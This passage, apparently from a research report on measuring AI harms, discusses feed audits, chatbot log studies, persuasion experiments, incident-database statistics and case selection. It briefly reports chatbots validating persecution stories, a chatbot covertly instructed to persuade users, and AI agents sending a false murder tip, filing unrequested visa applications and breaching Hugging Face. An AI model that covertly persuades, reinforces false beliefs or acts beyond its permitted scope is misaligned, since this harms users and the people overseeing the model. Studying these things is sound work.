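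A system that adapts to its users is harder to audit, because the auditor has to supply the users as well. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days, starting on the day of the 2024 US presidential election. A language model controlled each account and chose what to like and whom to follow, according to one of 14 personas based on census and survey data. Each persona had 80 accounts, some of which differed from the rest only in the age, gender or location that X could see. The comparison was then simple:

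effect of a profile detail = average feed with the detail − average feed without it, among accounts that behave alike

In ordinary data, older and younger users behave differently, so nobody can tell whether X is responding to their age or their clicks. In this study, both groups followed the same rules of behaviour. The effects of age, gender and location varied between personas and largely disappeared in the overall average. The type of feed had a clearer effect. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than its chronological feed. It did not significantly boost left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts.

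This is good causal evidence about X, but the accounts were run by software, so it can't show effects on people's opinions. Measuring those effects requires changing real users' feeds. Morosini and colleagues note that such experiments are strongest when the platform runs them, but platforms rarely do. Meta ran some during the 2020 US election, when it gave a group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. The change made a large difference to what they saw, which an audit of the feeds would have detected, but it had no measurable effect on their political attitudes.

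### Reading conversation logs

The company that runs a chatbot can look up what people ask it, which an auditor has to guess. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Clio, a tool in which language models rate and summarise conversations so that researchers don't have to read them.

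They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. This is narrower than a gradual loss of human influence over society, because it concerns one person in one situation. The researchers distinguish three kinds, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

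- *Reality distortion potential:* the conversation could lead to false beliefs. The person comes to think that the forest is degraded scrubland.
- *Value judgment distortion potential:* the user leaves a moral judgment to the chatbot. The person cares about the forest but adopts the view that economic needs should come first.
- *Action distortion potential:* the user hands over a decision or an action that depends on personal values. The person has the chatbot write a public comment, and it misstates their position.

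Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe kind, appearing in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people talked about relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, which ran to 50 to 100 exchanges or more, it wrote a user's romantic messages, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A rate just below one in 1,000 would still mean almost 100,000 such conversations for every 100 million.

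None of these figures measures the chatbot's effect on users. A user who asks whether the neighbours are spying may have believed it for years, and a user who requests a script for a break-up may delete it and telephone instead. The logs leave out what users think and do outside the conversation, and we can't observe what the same person would have thought or done without it. Sharma and colleagues found some users who acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and others who regretted sending a message it had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These cases come closer to showing an effect, but they appear in the logs only when users return and tell the chatbot, and someone who still believes the theory has little reason to do so.

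Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to the average conversation. Developers who train models on user ratings may therefore be rewarding this potential. The ratings could also mean that some people like to defer to someone else. Only some users leave ratings, and they usually do so before they have experienced the consequences.

In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around May 2025, and the new models may have contributed. The kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, which would affect the trend because the data include only conversations that users chose to rate. Or users may have come to trust chatbots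 more and so brought them more personal problems.

Anyone who repeats this kind of study should worry about false alarms, which can greatly inflate the measured rate of something rare. Suppose one conversation in 2,000 is severe, and a model finds all of these but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 1.5 million conversations, it would flag 750 correctly and about 1,500 wrongly, so the measured rate would be three times the true one. People therefore need to check a sample of the flagged conversations by hand, with the users' permission, as well as some that the model did not flag.

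### Experiments on persuasive conversations

An experiment can establish cause because researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the system. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a later difference between them must come from the system or from luck. Statisticians can calculate how likely luck alone is to produce a difference that large.

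Most experiments on AI persuasion are *survey experiments*, in which researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a chatbot and question them before and after. One of the largest studies of this kind, which Kobi Hackenburg and others published in *Science* in 2025, included three experiments. Its 76,977 participants each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The models were most persuasive in long conversations full of information.

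In a study published in *Nature* the same year, more than 2,000 American adults rated their preference between presidential candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary by the think tank AEI. This was roughly four times the average effect of the political ads that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. A 3.9-point shift doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters switched, since someone whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

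*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were again more persuasive than standard campaign ads, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

These results leave little doubt that a chatbot can change political opinions once a conversation about politics has started. However, Hackenburg and the other researchers said it was unclear whether people have such conversations when nobody pays them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, also states in its summary that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content "in experimental settings". It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that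 don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Nine months after the report appeared in February 2026, Velez and colleagues published a test under more ordinary conditions.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A *field experiment* randomly assigns people to different conditions during ordinary use of a system. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from three US states. The participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

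- One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

Universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it can come up in any conversation about jobs or money. They measured attitudes in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ.

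| Result | Hidden persuasion over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical ballot on basic income | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

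The open conversation shifted people's views about ten times as much as the hidden arguments did. One reason is that participants seldom encountered the hidden arguments. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-argument group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the hidden-argument group had seen basic income mentioned, even though the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

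Low exposure explains only part of the gap. To estimate the effect on people who received the arguments, the researchers divided the average effect by the extra share of people whom the hidden instructions had reached, which was 51 percentage points:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instructions affected attitudes only through those conversations. The result is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings also received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their attitudes didn't shift further. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. A passing mention during a chat about a household budget seems to persuade people much less than a debate does.

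The models could persuade people. In a side test, the researchers paid the same participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had a similar hidden instruction to present the topic favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Still, the tenfold difference probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while many people in the hidden group had last seen an argument days or weeks before the final survey. Among participants who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of that survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Whether people had a suitable conversation depended on what they chose to talk about, so the figure is only suggestive. Measuring the open conversation's effect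 after several weeks would have made the comparison fairer.

The main result is also close to the limit of what the experiment could detect. Its confidence interval just touches zero, and the shift is statistically significant in a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction. On the hypothetical ballot, the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a shift of 3.7 points, which would decide many elections. A more precise estimate would require a far larger study. A simple experiment needs roughly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift in an evenly split vote.

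Velez and colleagues argue that a company using hidden persuasion would lose customers, because participants exposed to it said in a survey that they found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted the chatbot about as much as the control group did and sent a similar number of messages, so the loss of customers is less certain than the researchers suggest.

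They also argue that outsiders could catch a company doing this, because the persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. This partly answers a concern that the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky raised in Scientific American about how to detect models designed around an antidemocratic ideology. Checking the answers would work well if the chatbot had the same instruction for everyone. But the instruction in this experiment depended on each person's views, so an auditor who averaged the answers across many accounts might have seen the arguments for and against basic income cancel out. The auditor would have to compare accounts with different opinions, as Morosini and colleagues did on X.

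The experiment is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could quietly sway a whole electorate by rewriting its chatbot's instructions. But it covered only one topic over eight weeks, and the instruction it tested was deliberately restrained. A company could also retrain the model to be more persuasive or feed it slanted sources. The results don't apply to people who ask for advice on how to vote, since they start the political conversation themselves. Such people seem to be rare. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

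### Consent

The most realistic way to test hidden persuasion is to try it on people who don't know they are in a study. Researchers from the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. For several months up to early 2025, they posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. Some accounts used false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. More than two thirds of the comments included either a claimed identity or an appeal to the other person's identity. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, and dropped their plans to publish after an outcry.

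The scientific argument for the secrecy was that people who expect persuasion may resist it. But users of this forum had asked other people to challenge their views, under rules that banned undisclosed AI, and they had no chance to refuse or withdraw from the experiment. Some replied to invented stories of abuse with sympathy or with experiences of their own. The experiment also gave later visitors to the forum a reason to wonder whether they were talking to a person.

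Velez and colleagues kept much of the realism without this. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, but not when or on what subject. The warning may have made them a little more resistant to persuasion, which is an acceptable drawback. The researchers also avoided candidates and parties. Because the chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions and was less likely to shift the group's overall opinion. Anyone planning a similar study could copy these choices, and should also tell participants at the end exactly what the chatbot was arguing and correct anything false it told them.

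Audits and log studies raise the same problem of consent, but to a lesser degree. Morosini and colleagues ran accounts on X that liked posts and followed people but wrote nothing, which limited their effect on other users. Sharma and colleagues published summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of individual messages. Both measures give the people involved less reason to object, though neither amounts to consent.

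### Which method for which question

An investigator should choose the method after deciding which of the four things needs proof.

| Question | Suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How common are AI-made political ads? | A count with a fixed search rule | Who saw them and whether they worked |
| Does a chatbot favour certain parties? | An audit with many questions, each repeated | Whether voters ask such questions and follow the answers |
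| Does a feed treat some users differently? | An audit with accounts that behave alike | Any effect on people |
| How often do users have a risky kind of conversation? | Log analysis, with human checks | What happened before and after the conversation |
| How persuasive is a model when people discuss politics with it? | A survey experiment with a later follow-up | How often such discussions happen |
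| Does a hidden change to a product shift opinions in ordinary use? | A field experiment | Other subjects, longer periods and stronger instructions |
| Did a past campaign change the result? | A comparison of similar places that saw more and less of it | Other differences between those places |

Combining several of these methods can give a rough answer that no single method could. For the Dutch voting advice, a survey or the companies' logs could show how many voters asked a chatbot, an audit could measure the slant, and an experiment could estimate how many people change their vote after a slanted answer. If 5% of voters asked and the slant moved 3% of them to the same party, that party would gain 0.15% of all votes, or less than a quarter of one seat in the 150-seat Dutch parliament. If both figures were twice as high, it would gain 0.6%, or almost one seat. Without measurements of both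 figures, we can't tell which estimate is closer to what happened in October 2025.

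## Telling rising harm from rising use

The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites these figures under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". But the count could have risen without AI becoming any more harmful, because it depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm that someone records

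*Exposure* is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. If twice as many people use a chatbot that is as safe as before, the count of reported cases doubles. It also doubles if journalists report twice the share of cases.

Self-driving cars allow a rare check on such counts, because California makes companies that test them report every collision and the miles they drive. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AIID's monthly counts from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, so the AIID's figures were almost useless for telling when collisions were rising. Part of the mismatch is probably because the AIID also covers crashes outside California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the AIID's count stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared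 to fall, though that could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to make the same correction for frontier AI as a whole. Their index of incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while their index of use more than quadrupled each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Incidents per use fell in 44 of 45 versions of the calculation, but the size of the fall depends heavily on the data. AIID incidents per dollar that businesses spent on AI models fell by 91% in two years. OpenAI's moderation actions per ChatGPT message, the only pair in which both figures came from the same company, fell by 12.5% in one year. The incident index also mixes lawsuits, banned accounts and news reports, so it can't show whether any particular harm became more or less common.

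### A narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues, who describe six filters that keep many cases out of databases, also propose a way to separate harm from exposure. It starts with a question in a fixed form: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" For the Dutch voting advice, one could ask: among chatbot conversations in which Dutch voters ask which party to choose, in how many per election does the chatbot recommend a party that fits the voter's views poorly?

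The subject and opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. The analyst estimates both for two periods, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

1. **Direct measurement** from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. **Proxy measures**, which means combining several partial sources.
3. **Expert judgment**, in which specialists give a plausible range.
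4. **Abstention**, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

Confidence in the result is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates. The analyst then divides harm by exposure for each period and classifies the change:

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | *Mitigating:* safeguards may be working, so keep watching | *Escalating:* act urgently |
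| **Exposure falls** | *Receding:* keep existing measures | *Concentrating:* protect the smaller group still at risk |

If either trend is unknown or too close to flat, the question is *unclassifiable*.

The method works well for self-driving cars. Mengesha and colleagues found that crash reports in US federal data nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the miles driven more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, which makes the trend mitigating.

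### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

Their main example is harder, because nobody publishes the number of harmful conversations. They asked in how many conversations per calendar year a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. "Harm" here means a bad response, whether or not anyone was injured.

They had to use proxy measures, above all the rates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The calculation has four steps:

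1. **Count the users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%, gives roughly 34 million US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. **Estimate exposure.** OpenAI reported that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every week and every chatbot, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
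3. **Estimate the failure rate.** From OpenAI's test results, the researchers assumed that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. **Multiply** the conversations by the failure rate, month by month.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harm (undesired responses) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
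| Harm per exposure | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The classification is therefore mitigating, even though the total rose by two thirds. Since exposure tripled, harm per exposure would have had to fall to a third of its earlier level, or 0.20, to keep the total constant. A person who opened one of these conversations in 2025 was less likely to get a bad response than in 2024, but more people got one. The lower rate matters most to an engineer checking whether a safeguard works, and the higher total to a crisis service deciding how many staff it needs. Neither figure measures the net effect, which would also count the people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help.

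Annual totals also hide a fall in undesired responses late in 2025. On the same assumptions, these responses peaked at more than 600,000 a month in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. A claim in January 2026 that this harm was rising would have been true of 2025 as a whole, even though the harm had fallen over the preceding five months. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such reversals within a period.

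### What the result depends on

The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by an assumed failure rate. When they divide harm by exposure again, they get that failure rate back. The 0.60 for 2024 is simply the assumed 60%. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, about 44% of that year's conversations took place by July, 20% in August and September, and 36% later:

0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

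One advantage of this is that the ratio would stay the same if the true share of users in these conversations were 0.3% instead of 0.15% throughout, because both exposure and harm would double. But the classification then depends almost entirely on the failure rates. The self-driving car example doesn't have this problem, because the data on crashes and miles come from separate sources.

The failure rates are weak evidence of how much harm occurred. In OpenAI's automated test, the October version of GPT-5 met the company's standard for responses 91% of the time, and the August version 77%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A response could also fall short of the standard without encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. The figure of 4 million is therefore probably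 much too high to quote as a count of harmful conversations.

The trend has better support. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses in ordinary traffic fell by 65% after it introduced new safeguards and the October model, close to the 60% drop (from 20% to 8%) that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. The earlier part of the trend is less certain. Their figures imply that the October model gave 87% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model, but clinicians who compared the two on difficult conversations found only 52% fewer. If the August version was no better than GPT-4o and the clinicians' figure is right for the October model, harm per exposure in 2025 would be about 0.49 and the total almost 6 million. The classification would still be mitigating, but by a much smaller margin.

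OpenAI also measured its own product while facing lawsuits over such conversations. The calculation assumes that competitors' chatbots improved at the same pace, an assumption that mattered more in 2025, when ChatGPT had a smaller share of the traffic. Most of the suicides that made headlines involved teenagers, and many teenagers use character chatbots designed to agree with them. Character.AI, the largest of these services, grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million. Responses to teenagers could have got worse even as the average improved, so a separate question about them would be worth the extra work.

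### How sure the classification is

To show how uncertain their classification is, Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an *uncertainty factor*. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so harm in 2024 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 4.8 million. They then draw random values from these ranges many times and classify each draw.

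With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The researchers do not report these shares directly. They subtract the 14% from the 82% and count only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable. They then split this 68% between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions, so the published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

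The adjustment deliberately penalizes doubt about the direction of a trend. In the simulation, the probability that these conversations became safer is about 82%, not 58.6%. The 82% depends on uncertainty factors that the researchers describe as rough estimates. The simulation also treats harm and exposure as independent, although in this case the researchers calculated one from the other. I would trust the comparison of failure rates more than any of these percentages.

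Trends are still usually safer to estimate than levels, because a constant error cancels out. A database that captures one case in fifty in both years will show the right growth, but if it captures one in ten in the second year, it will overstate growth. Coverage can easily rise like this once a few lawsuits have drawn reporters to a subject.

### What composite stories do to a total

The AIID could have given a very different impression of the same harm. The language-model search mentioned earlier counted two harmful conversations for 2024 and at least 10,014 for 2025, a 5,000-fold increase, while the number of individual cases rose from two to six.

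Most of the minimum for 2025 appears to come from one entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title begins "At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots". The entry rests on a single article, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors*, about research by the analysis company Graphika. Graphika's report, *Character Flaws*, found more than 10,000 chatbots that presented themselves as sexualised minors or engaged in role-play featuring them. It discussed "self-harm buddies" separately. The 10,000 is therefore a count of chatbots, not conversations, and concerns a different harm. The entry's title merged the two subjects, and the language model then used the number as given.

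In the self-harm example, this mistake had little effect. Mengesha and colleagues use database counts only as a lower bound on the true harm, and 10,014 is far below 4 million. For a rarer harm, a wrong lower bound could determine the result, because the simulation discards every draw below it. Before using a total, an analyst should therefore check what the numbers measure in the few entries that contribute most to it.

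### Deliberate attacks

The method assumes that more use creates more opportunities for harm, and that someone can measure that use. With fraud, hacking and propaganda, the attacker decides how many opportunities there are and has a strong reason to hide the number. Failed attempts mostly go unreported.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify investment scams that use deepfakes. Americans made about 48,000 complaints about investment fraud to the FBI in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. The useful denominator is the number of people whom scammers approached with a deepfake, which nobody knows. If that number tripled, attempts became less successful on average. Dividing instead by the number of people whom scammers could reach online, which hardly changed, would suggest that the danger had grown by half. The complaint data are also limited, since the FBI began to report separately on AI only in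 2025, and older surveys suggest fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to an official body or consumer organisation. The researchers were right to leave the question unclassified.

The attempt to classify cyberattacks on large financial firms failed for similar reasons. Recorded breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In most cases the data did not include the size of the firm, so the apparent fall could be due to how the breaches were recorded.

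Influence operations are likely to cause the same difficulty. If a developer bans twice as many propaganda accounts as it did last year, there may be more propagandists, or its detection may have improved. Trout and colleagues point out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. A developer could help tell these apart by publishing how many accounts it examined and by running the same detector on samples from both years. But if propagandists switched to a downloaded model after a ban, the ban would still look like a success.

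### When to use surveys or platform data

Some harms are too common for a list of incidents to be useful. If a noticeable share of schoolchildren have had a classmate make a sexual deepfake of them, a survey can estimate that share much better than a collection of news stories. Surveys can also capture slow changes, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. Incident records are likely to undercount these changes, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children.

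Measuring rare or private events requires data from the platforms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a survey of 10,000 weekly users would include only about 15 people with signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and some of them would not want to say so. A company can search millions of conversations, but to track change over time it has to keep its definitions and detection method fixed. OpenAI warns that its later measurements may not be comparable with its earlier ones. Running the new method on a stored sample of old conversations, with suitable privacy protection, would solve much of this problem.

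A research team could track chatbot voting advice over time, without waiting for incidents, by repeating the same voter survey and the same chatbot audit before each election. The survey would measure how many voters ask chatbots for advice, and the audit would measure how biased the answers are, so the team could tell whether use or bias had increased.

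## Choosing which cases to study closely

Close investigation is expensive. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt, a scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments, had a budget of about A$30 million, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), 115 witnesses gave evidence and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. A regulator or research team with several hundred recorded cases may be able to study only five of them closely, and on a far smaller scale.

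Drawing those five at random would be unbiased, but a sample that small could easily be unrepresentative. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population in which a variable ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the samples' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.009. With five cases it was about 0.128, so roughly one sample in three would miss the true average by more than 0.128. Seawright and Gerring recommend choosing a few cases deliberately, for what each can show about the rest. In simulations by Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), some rules for choosing cases led to valid conclusions about causes much more reliably than others.

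### What each kind of case teaches

| Kind of case | What it teaches best | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | How bad the outcome can get, and how several defences failed together | It may be a freak event |
| Near miss | A weakness, and whatever stopped the harm | Luck can look like a safeguard |
| Repeated failure | Why nobody fixed the problem the first time | One editor's interest can make a failure look frequent |
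| Full records or an official inquiry | Causes inside organisations | Such cases are often old and mostly concern public bodies |
| Natural comparison group | Whether a suspected cause made a difference | The groups may differ in other ways |
| Failed influence attempt | What persuasion needs besides a capable model | The operator may simply have been incompetent |
| Safeguard that worked | Which measures to keep or copy | Few people record a success |

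Many cases belong in several rows. Good records deserve the most weight, because without them an investigator can learn little from the other kinds of case. If a user dies after months of conversation with a chatbot and the company has deleted the conversations, an investigation may establish little beyond the death. Even a modest inquiry is worthwhile. After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, limited voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons, according to GovAI, although their narrow scope left important questions open.

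Near misses are worth studying closely, mainly because they can show a defence working. Nobody has been hurt, so the people involved have less reason to call their lawyers or hide what they did. Near misses also tend to outnumber accidents, so patterns become visible sooner. Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream* summarises a proposal by Jonathan Bair, Steven Bellovin and others for companies to report hacks and near misses to a neutral body, so that everyone can learn what works as well as what doesn't.

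The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police would be a good case to study closely, because an investigator could find out why the spam filter caught it. If the filter detected something common to machine-written messages, other agencies should install it. If one odd word triggered it, the next false tip may reach a detective. But studying near misses can't replace studying severe cases, because the small failures that a company catches every week may have different causes from the rare severe failure that it misses.

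When a failure repeats, the investigator turns from the system to the people around it. In the visa application case, the interesting question is why nobody at Anthropic noticed the first application before the model sent 19 more. Richards and colleagues recount that the Detroit police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

Failed influence attempts show what propagandists find difficult. None of the five covert campaigns that OpenAI described in 2024 spread far, although all of them used a language model to write, so they probably didn't fail for lack of text. An investigator could learn more by comparing one of them with a campaign that used similar tools and found an audience.

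### Matching the case to the question

Social scientists choose a case by how it relates to what researchers already believe. A *typical* case fits the existing explanation well, so it suits tracing how a cause leads to its effect. In one AIID incident, a caller cloned a man's voice, posed as his lawyer and tricked his parents into paying supposed legal fees. Because the outcome is unsurprising, an investigator can concentrate on how the fraud worked, including where the caller found a recording, what convinced the parents and whether the bank asked any questions.

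An *extreme* case has an unusual value on a single variable. Scammers allegedly used AI-generated pictures to convince a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt. Over 18 months, she reportedly divorced her husband and sent the scammers $850,000. Because the loss was so large, causes that are hard to detect in other scams may be easier to find in this one, but the case is a poor guide to how much victims usually lose.

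A *deviant* case is one that the existing explanation predicts badly. Seawright and Gerring define the two measures like this:

extremeness = |actual value − average value| ÷ standard deviation

deviance = |actual value − value the explanation predicts|

The French case may be extreme without being deviant, since a huge loss might be expected after 18 months of daily attention. Meta's 2020 election experiment is deviant for anyone who believes that people's attitudes follow their feeds, because it changed the feeds without measurably changing attitudes. Explaining that result would produce a better theory, which would then need to be tested on other cases.

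Seawright (2016), in *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, later argued for choosing such cases by their suspected cause. Someone who suspects that very long conversations make chatbots harmful would pick the users with the longest conversations, whatever happened to them. This is good advice for studying AI influence, because the outcome is often unknown but the length of a conversation is in the logs.

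Seawright and Gerring list four more types:

- An *influential* case is one that could change an overall result by itself. The AIID entry about "at least 10,000" chatbots, which supplied most of the minimum total for self-harm in 2025, is an example.
- *Diverse* cases cover the full range of a variable, such as one chatbot from each major developer.
- *Most similar* cases are alike except for the suspected cause. They are the natural comparison group in the table above. The four chatbots in the Dutch test come close: one of them favoured the same two parties much more often than the four did on average, so an investigator could look for what set it apart.
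- *Most different* cases have the suspected cause and the outcome in common, but little else.

Two further types of case are chosen for how well a theory is expected to do in them. Levy's *Case Studies* traces both to the political scientist Harry Eckstein. In a *least-likely* case, the theory is unlikely to hold, so its success is strong evidence for it. Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the song about making it in New York. Americans tend to have firm views about presidential candidates, and campaign ads hardly change them. The chatbot that moved likely Trump voters towards Kamala Harris therefore succeeded in a least-likely case for AI persuasion.

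In a *most-likely* case, everything favours the theory, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues was close to a most-likely case for hidden persuasion, because few people have firm views on the subject and the participants were paid to keep talking. The tiny effect would be even stronger evidence against the theory if the hidden instruction had been less restrained. Levy points out that nobody should change their mind by much if a theory succeeds in a most-likely case or fails in a least-likely one.

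### What two inquiries added to the news

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the simple calculation behind Robodebt, which began in 2015. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

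For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose their job and claim benefits in the second half. The software would spread that income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Although the person had correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 each fortnight. Some of the demands went back to 2010. Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026) puts the number of wrongly issued debts at 470,000 and the cost to the government at about A$2.4 billion.

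By the end of 2016, critics had said publicly that averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful. A careful newspaper reader could therefore have identified the fault, but not why the scheme went on until November 2019. That took people with the power to demand documents. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) and the anti-corruption commission between them established that:

- government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law;
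- the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and a senior official had misled colleagues in another department by telling them that the scheme would not use it;
- when the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, another senior official intentionally misled that office, which then cleared the scheme.

Some of the 57 recommendations point to other causes that outsiders could hardly have seen. The Royal Commission wanted departments to stop leaving legal advice in draft without recording why, and to document the assumptions behind their estimates of savings. It also wanted the tribunal that hears welfare appeals to publish its important first decisions. Members of that tribunal had rejected averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each of those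 decisions dealt with one person's case, and together they didn't stop the scheme.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that dual nationality counted as a risk factor. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) blames an algorithm based on racial profiling. The system gave no reasons for a high risk score. The authority had to prove that the system was efficient, which gave it an incentive to recover as much money as possible.

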